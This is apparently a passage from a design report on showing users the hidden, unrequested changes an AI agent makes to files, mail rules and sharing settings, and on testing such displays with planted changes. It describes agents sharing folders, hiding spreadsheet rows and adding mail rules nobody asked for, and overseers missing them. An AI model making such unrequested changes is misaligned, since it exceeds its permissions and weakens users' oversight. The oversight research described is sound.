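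The hidden row meets these tests least well, because the manager may have wanted it. The sample still lists it third because she has to decide about it before the supplier gets the file. Her request makes clear that the budget is going to the supplier, so the program can use the heading "Before you send". When a request gives no hint of the user's next step, the program should leave out that heading and put the open questions last.

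*Sidekick* (2026), a design for communicating with agents that operate a computer, proposes using colors to show the impact of an agent's edits to a presentation. A new font would count as low impact and a new overall style as high. Nobody has tested this use of color, and visible difference is the wrong measure of a hidden change's impact.

### Evidence on effect-first wording

The closest experiment tested approval requests, which a person answers before the agent acts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers each approve or refuse 12 proposed actions. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has built a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the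 request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved, of 120 | Harmless actions approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
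| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The last two rows matter most here because they differ only in presentation. After the researchers adjusted for the type and length of the task, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the effect-first display. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true difference could be zero. Most of the improvement in the table came from giving people the facts. A designer who has to choose should therefore include all the facts before improving the wording.

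The effect-first display didn't help with violations that depended on several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain such a case. If an agent moves a contract into the budget folder, the display should show how the move changes who can open the contract: "The agent moved this contract into the budget folder. 61 people can open that folder, so they can now open the contract."

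*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting an agent's work. In one of its studies, 12 people judged answers that an agent had found on the web. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. But several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, which is a good argument for showing results before steps.

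The researchers then built a fuller version of the list, linked to the agent's steps, and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The list marked each satisfied requirement with a green check mark, which the researchers suspect may have added to the false confidence. For this reason, the sample display for the budget has no check marks.

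*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a smaller test in which eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They got 93% right with a purpose-built display and 80% with an existing dashboard. They knew from the questions what to look for, but nobody will ask the manager about a price list.

There is little evidence on how well people understand sharing settings. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) reports a survey in which at least a quarter of users said they didn't fully understand the permissions that apps request for Google Drive. The survey result is about app permissions, not sharing with groups or through links, but it is a reason to keep terms like `role: reader` out of a display.

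None of these studies tests hidden changes directly. Nobody seems to have compared "57 more people can open this folder" with "permission added" on users who had no reason to suspect the agent had shared anything.

### Showing everything or only what matters

Tam and Greenberg describe a housing subdivision in the Canadian town of Canmore, where developers and the town's administrators exchanged many versions of the plan. One version added a gate at the main entrance. The administrators approved the plan without noticing the gate, which was a small mark on a complicated drawing with many other changes. The mistake was discovered only after the gate was built. The developers had not tried to hide the change, and said they had told a member of staff.

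Both sides of the argument can use this case. A full list of differences would have included the gate, but as one entry among many. If the list had shown only important differences, it would have been short enough to read, but it would have included the gate only if its designer had thought of gates. Designers of displays for agents have the same difficulty, because the next agent will change something they didn't think to include.

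Showing every change can overwhelm people, though. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), eight people used an Excel agent that highlighted every cell it affected. They found this too much and preferred to see how the agent had calculated the results.

People also pay less attention to messages they see often. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* followed people over a five-day workweek with brain imaging and eye tracking. Their attention to warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In both studies, and in a brain-imaging experiment with 25 people in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a warning that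 kept changing its appearance held attention better.

A display's colors should stay the same from day to day, because users rely on them to recognize what is urgent, but its wording can vary. The heading can state the specific change, such as "57 more people can open the budget folder", instead of always reading "Review agent changes". Whether this has the same benefit as changing the colors is untested. A task with no unrequested changes should get one line, so that a full display remains unusual.

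A reasonable compromise is a layered display, with the changes that need a decision in the first layer and all changes in the second. But people may never open the second layer. In the Grunde-McLaughlin study that used the flowchart, five of the 12 participants didn't look at every screenshot behind a claim, even though checking was their whole task.

A bad experience may not make people more careful for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent that sometimes made errors. Some errors made a visible test fail, while others were silent and passed the tests. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task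 came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a manager who catches one unwanted mail rule may be skimming again two tasks later.

Users may also not know to look when a failure is serious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate descriptions of failures, and they thought the failures they considered more severe were harder to notice.

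The second layer should therefore contain only changes the user asked for and trivial ones such as timestamps. Any other unrequested or unclear change belongs in the first layer, even if it is small. The link to the second layer should also list the changes it contains. The manager may not open a link that reads "18 figures updated, 26 emails archived", but if it read "25 emails archived, 1 deleted", she could notice the deletion without opening it.

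### Where to put it

A summary at the end of the task suits the full display, because it can cover files, mail and settings on one screen. It has to reach the user without her looking for it. Tam and Greenberg describe TeamWave Workplace, a program in which groups kept documents in virtual rooms. People had to log in, go to a room and look around to find out whether anything had changed. They did this too rarely, missed changes even when they looked, and became reluctant to leave anything urgent there. A change display behind a menu would probably have the same problem. Only the manager receives the summary, so it doesn't inform the colleagues who share the folder.

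A marker inside the content view can also reach non-technical users. For example, a spreadsheet could show a colored band where row 14 used to be, with the words "Row 14 hidden by the agent on 7 October. Show." This works only for changes that have a place on the screen, and only if the reader scrolls there. The program should draw the band over the sheet and not write it into the workbook. Otherwise, if the row contains a freight cost and the user sends the budget to a supplier, the supplier will see the notice that the row is hidden.

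The settings screen is the right place for a note on a mail rule. In Outlook, the agent could put the note in the rule's name, such as "Invoices (created by agent, 7 October)". That will help someone who opens the list of rules next spring to look for missing mail, but it won't prompt anyone to open the list.

For mail rules, a later reminder that counts the emails they have caught may be more useful than any of these: "Since 7 October, the invoice rule has moved 31 emails out of your inbox. Five were not from the supplier." One reminder after two weeks is enough, unless the rule later catches mail from a new sender. Users would soon stop reading a weekly reminder. For the budget, a good combination is the summary, markers at row 14 and cell D9, and one reminder about the rule.

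Some researchers think that any display after the task comes too late. Sabouri and colleagues built an agent that pauses at each important step, and compared it with one that does the work and then summarizes it. With the pausing agent, the 16 participants found slightly more problems per session (2.12 versus 1.75) and could explain the agent's work in more detail, but they completed about half the subtasks with either agent. Watching an agent work is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions as the screen changed.

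Pausing does let the manager stop a hidden change before it takes effect. If the manager refuses the new group, nobody in it gets to read the budget. An agent could therefore ask first about the few changes where a wrong guess would do too much harm, such as outside forwarding or a public link, and leave the rest for the summary.

### The coverage note

The last line of the poor version is "settings.delegates no changes", but the program couldn't read the delegates. If an agent working in the manager's browser had added one, she would still have read that there were no changes.

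For every kind of state, a display has to distinguish between changed, unchanged and unknown. It should use a sentence for each of the last two, never a blank space, and shouldn't give them the same icon or color. "No hidden changes found" is too vague even when the program did check, because it leaves out what the program checked. "No changes found to automatic forwarding" is better. A "not checked" line should give the reason and, if possible, a link to the screen where the user can check.

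The program that supplied Hossain and colleagues' display makes the same distinction by returning "unknown" when its records are incomplete. It caught 86% of violations that built up over several steps when it had full records, but 64% when it had partial records. A finding of no violations is therefore less reliable when records are missing. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One of them ranked the list of requirements first for this reason, and felt that the other designs conveyed unwarranted confidence.

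Users may read too much into a clean result no matter how carefully a designer words it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and report that one of the developers' shortcuts was to treat test results as guarantees of correct code. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had instructions saying that the tests covered only basic functions, but they still missed most of the silent errors.

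So a general disclaimer is unlikely to be enough. The display should show each limit next to the result it qualifies, and put a serious gap in the headline. If the program couldn't read the budget folder's permissions, the display should begin, "We couldn't check who can open the budget folder." To keep the note short, the program can leave out anything the agent couldn't have changed, such as the calendar if the agent had no access to it.

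### What undo can't take back

Reversing a change restores a setting. It doesn't reverse what happened while the setting was in force.

| What the manager clicks | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "Q3 partners" | The 57 people can no longer open the folder | Copies they downloaded, and whatever they read |
| Delete the mail rule | New invoices reach the inbox | Invoices already filed and marked as read |
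| Turn off forwarding | New mail stays in the mailbox | Emails already sent to the other address |
| Put the comment back | The warning is in the workbook again | Any budget that went out without it |
| Restore the limit on D9 | The cell refuses new entries outside the range | A wrong figure that someone has already typed |

Next to "Delete the rule", the display can offer to move the filed invoices back to the inbox and mark them as unread. For emails that have left the mailbox, it can only list the messages and their recipients so that the manager can decide whom to call.

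Each reversal should undo only one change. Replacing the workbook with the saved copy would bring back the comment, the row and the limit on D9, but would also discard the 18 new figures and anything a colleague has typed since. Before restoring a setting, the program should also check that it is still as the agent left it. If a colleague has since given D9 a new limit, restoring the old one would overwrite it.

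Reversing a change can also cause problems. If the supplier's contact belongs to "Q3 partners", removing the group ends access for the one outsider who needs the budget, so the sample offers to share the workbook with the contact instead. In the eight-person study by Sabouri and colleagues, five people hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict what else would change. A short preview such as "This will end access for 57 people, including the supplier's contact" should reduce that worry.

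Some reversals may do less than the user expects. According to *Revealing the Weaknesses of File Sharing System on Cloud Storages* (2020), people could still open a shared Google Drive file after its owner had put it in the trash, and Drive kept the same address when an owner made a public file private, so people who already had the link could still use it. Google may have changed both behaviors since then. A developer can check by removing access in a test folder and trying the old link from an outside account.

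After a change is reversed, the display should show how long the exposure lasted, for example: "Access removed. 57 people could open the budget folder from 15:10 to 15:52. We can't tell whether any of them did. Your administrator may be able to check."

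## Testing whether hidden changes are caught

The finance manager may not learn that the agent hid row 14, either because the program never detects it or because she skips the line that reports it. If the program detects 85% of hidden changes and she notices 65% of those it shows her, she learns of only about 55%. A developer couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the program should check more of the workbook or report changes more clearly, so the program and the reader need separate tests.

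Both tests use *planted changes*, which are known changes that someone makes on purpose to see whether the display, or its reader, catches them.

### Planting changes for the tool

The tester copies real files and mail into a test account, takes the first snapshot, makes the planted changes and runs the display. Real files are better than fresh samples because they contain old filters, links and comments. The tester should make each change the way an agent would, since hiding a row in Excel and hiding it with a Python library may leave different records.

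Before running the display, the tester writes down what the display should report for each change. A message such as "The workbook changed" doesn't count as catching a hidden row.

| Kind | An obvious planted change | A subtle one |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Turn on "anyone with the link" | Move a contractor's expiry date from Friday to next summer |
| Mail rules and forwarding | Add a rule that deletes mail | Set an existing rule to stop later rules |
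| Spreadsheet structure | Hide a sheet | Shorten a named range by one row |
| Properties and comments | Delete a comment | Reword a comment and keep its author and date |
| Attachments | Remove a file | Replace a file with another of the same name and size |

Research on AI systems that review scientific papers shows why both columns matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system found more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was useless because the errors were too easy for the models. In the final version, the best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

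Those systems were given only the edited papers, whereas a change display also has an earlier snapshot. But Litvak also cites research in which language models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions. A developer who has a model compare the versions should therefore include many deletions in the test.

The coverage note needs a test too. The tester can withdraw the program's permission to read mail filters and then add a filter. The correct result is "not checked". When Hossain and colleagues tested the program behind their approval display on 120 violations, it raised an alert for 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. They counted the unknowns as misses in the overall rate. A developer should do the same but also report misses and unknowns separately, because a user who reads "not checked" can still check manually.

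### Why 34 out of 40 can mislead

Suppose a tester plants eight changes of each kind, with these results:

| Kind | Planted | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 8 | 8 | 68% to 100% |
| Mail rules and forwarding | 8 | 8 | 68% to 100% |
| Spreadsheet structure | 8 | 4 | 22% to 78% |
| Properties and comments | 8 | 7 | 53% to 98% |
| Attachments | 8 | 7 | 53% to 98% |
| Total | 40 | 34 (85%) | 71% to 93% |

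The Wilson interval comes from two formulas, in which p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```
center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For the total, the center is 0.819 and the margin 0.110, which gives 71% to 93%.

The display caught 85% of hidden changes overall but only half of those in spreadsheets. A manager who mostly has agents edit budgets would be relying on the display where it performs worst. The developer should publish a score for each kind of change and set a pass mark for each.

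Many misses are systematic, but the intervals are calculated as if each one happened by chance. Suppose the eight spreadsheet changes were two hidden rows, two hidden sheets, two altered validation rules and two shortened named ranges, and the display failed to show any of the changes to validation rules and named ranges. The program probably doesn't read those settings, so it will miss such changes every time. Adding types of change that the test hasn't covered is more useful than planting a hundred more of the same, which would only confirm this.

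A display with a perfect score may still miss some changes. One with a true miss rate of 9.5% would catch all 30 planted changes in about one test out of 20. As a rule of thumb, after n catches without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/n. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 catches in a row.

### False alarms and flattering tests

A display that flagged everything would catch every planted change, so a test also needs to count false alarms. Litvak didn't measure them, but notes that the more successful systems generally raised more issues. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers, measured both catches and false alarms. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the tool caught, and checked by hand all 316 potential mistakes it had flagged in 60 published papers.

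A change display raises a false alarm when it reports a change that never happened, attributes a colleague's edit to the agent, or labels a requested change as unrequested. The tester can check for these errors by running the display on copies where nothing changed, where only timestamps changed, where a colleague made the edits, and where the agent did exactly what the user asked.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of warnings false, because most real tasks contain no unwanted changes. The program that Hossain and colleagues tested raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless actions. Suppose a display has that false-alarm rate per task, catches 85% of unwanted changes, and handles 1,000 tasks, 50 of which contain an unwanted change. It would raise about 43 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so the manager would find nothing wrong after almost half of the warnings.

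Planted changes can also make a tool look better than it is, depending on who chooses them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an earlier study in which a researcher planted 17 errors in a company spreadsheet and the two best checking tools scored 80% and 84%. Aurigemma and Panko then tried two other tools on 97 errors that students had made by accident. Five people ran both tools and recorded which errors each one flagged. Out of 970 chances to catch an error, the tools caught five. The tools differed between the studies, and Aurigemma and Panko tested only automatic flagging, so the comparison overstates the effect of planting. Still, people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define, which are also the easiest for a program to find.

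Someone other than the display's developer should choose the planted changes. The tester should also run real agents on ordinary tasks in the test account, compare the results by hand, and add to the collection any hidden changes the agents make.

### How well people find planted errors in spreadsheets

Researchers have measured for decades how many planted errors people find in spreadsheets. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students each inspected a spreadsheet that contained eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, and then in groups of three they found 83%. The groups only combined the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

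Other experiments produced similar figures. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites two by Galletta and colleagues in which individuals found 51% and 66% of planted errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. The result doesn't seem to depend on whether the errors were planted, because people found 56% of the 97 accidental errors in Aurigemma and Panko's study.

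Detection rates vary widely by type of error, which the averages don't show. In an experiment by Anderson, 65 people with an average of almost seven years' experience found 37% of the errors overall. Only 15% of them noticed a number stored as text, which 82% of the checking tools caught. The tools did much worse than people on incorrect ranges, at 9% against 57%. This is another reason to test the program and the reader separately, since one may catch what the other misses. Experience may not help much. Panko cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster but found no more errors.

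These rates apply only partly to hidden changes. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and Panko tried to stop them from hurrying. A manager who wants to send a budget this afternoon isn't looking for errors, so she will probably catch fewer unless the changes are displayed to her. For changes outside the content view, the detection rate should be close to zero.

The experiments are less informative about a manager who has a display. Reading six sentences is much easier than inspecting hundreds of formulas, so she may well notice more than 60% of the changes, but a developer would have to measure that.

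The group results suggest an easy improvement, which is to have several people check separately. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of every trio of participants and estimated that three people would together correct 81% of the errors without meeting. If all errors were equally hard to find and people found them independently, three people who each find 63% would together find 95%. The real groups reached 83%, which suggests that some errors escape almost everyone. Sending the display to the colleague who wrote the rebate comment would still help, since she would recognize a deletion that means little to the manager.

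### A study with readers

The reader test measures whether people notice more hidden changes with the display than without it. The participants should be office workers who use shared files and email. Many participants in studies of agent oversight so far were programmers or technology company employees.

In one workable design, 60 people each review 12 finished tasks. For every task, they see the request, the agent's final message and the resulting workbook or inbox. For six, they also see the display. Two of the 12 tasks contain a planted change, one shown with the display and one without. Participants learn at the start that the work may contain problems, but not how many.

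Each task, including those with planted changes, should appear equally often with and without the display. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed a silent error ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so an uneven split of tasks could easily be mistaken for an effect of the display. The share also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, so it is better to withhold results until the end.

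The researchers should measure:

- Noticing: the share of planted changes that participants mention when asked, "Is there anything here you would want to fix or ask about?" A question about hidden rows would give the answer away.
- Correct explanation: whether they can say what the change does, such as who can now open the folder. Two people who don't know which version the participant saw should score the answers.
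- Time: how long participants take to decide, reported separately for right and wrong decisions.
- False suspicion: how often they report a problem, or undo a change the user asked for, when the task contains no planted change.

Confidence is worth recording too, but it can't replace any of these measures. Panko's students were overconfident when they worked alone, and so were participants in several studies of AI agents.

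A display that shortens tasks isn't always an improvement, because it may have led people to stop checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, when people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, so the new display did save time.

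Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also let participants browse the web freely. Many redid the agent's task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. In a test of hidden changes, participants should be able to open the Share dialog or the mail settings, as they could at work, but the time limit should be close to what a busy person would spend. The researchers should record which screens participants open.

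The number of participants affects how precisely a test can measure whether the display helps. If 24 of 60 people noticed the change without the display and 39 of 60 noticed it with the display, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 42. With 12 people in each group, and 5 and 8 of them noticing, the difference would be the same, but the interval would run from 14 points worse with the display to 64 points better.

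If only two of 12 tasks contain a planted change, each person provides just two useful observations, so the study needs many participants. An even split gives far more data per person, but people who find a problem in every other task will keep looking for the next one. Hossain and colleagues, who used an even split, recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

They also recommend showing people summaries that are deliberately wrong. For a change display, the researchers could add a third group whose display leaves out the planted change. If these people notice the change less often than people with no display, a clean-looking display makes readers less careful, and each change the program misses does more harm than the tool test suggests.

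### When a display that passed stops working

A display can stop working although nobody has touched its code.

| What changes | How the display fails | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The product gains a new setting | The program doesn't read the setting, so the display omits it from both the changes and the coverage note | A field in the provider's documentation, or a switch on the settings page, that the snapshot lacks |
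| The agent gains a new tool | The agent makes a kind of change that nobody planted in the test | A tool in the agent's current list, or in the action log, that wasn't there at the last test |
| A feed changes its format | The program skips entries or misreads them | Unfamiliar event types, or no events on a day when the log contains successful writes |
| The reporting tool loses a permission | Reads fail, and a badly written program treats the failures as empty lists | Refused requests, more "not checked" lines, or a list that is suddenly empty |
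| A provider updates the language model that sorts the changes | The same change moves from "unrequested" to "requested" | Different results on saved examples |

The last failure can happen without any announcement. Litvak recorded the date of every run because providers update several of the models without changing their names. A developer should save the date and results of each test, and run each model-based step several times because the model's answers can vary.

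An automatic check can catch many of these failures early. Once a day, a program can hide a row, add a mail rule and share a file in a test account, confirm that the display reports all three, and undo them. If one is missing, the program should alert the operator and put a warning on users' displays until someone has found the cause. This check won't reveal new settings or tools, so someone still has to compare the current lists of both with those from the last test.

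The full set of planted changes is worth running before release, after any change in the table, and every three months or so in case a change went unnoticed. Google's access controls for agents are due to take effect on 1 February 2027, so it makes sense to schedule a run for that week. The reader study costs much more and needs repeating only when the wording, order or layout changes substantially, or when the display goes to a different group of users.

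After fixing a failure, the developer needs new planted changes, because a display can pass the old ones without being any better at showing others. Hossain and colleagues built 36 pairs of test scenarios, used 12 while developing their program and kept 24 for the final test. In the invented example, the developer should keep the four missed spreadsheet changes in the collection to check whether the same fault returns, but the next published score should come from changes the developer hasn't seen.
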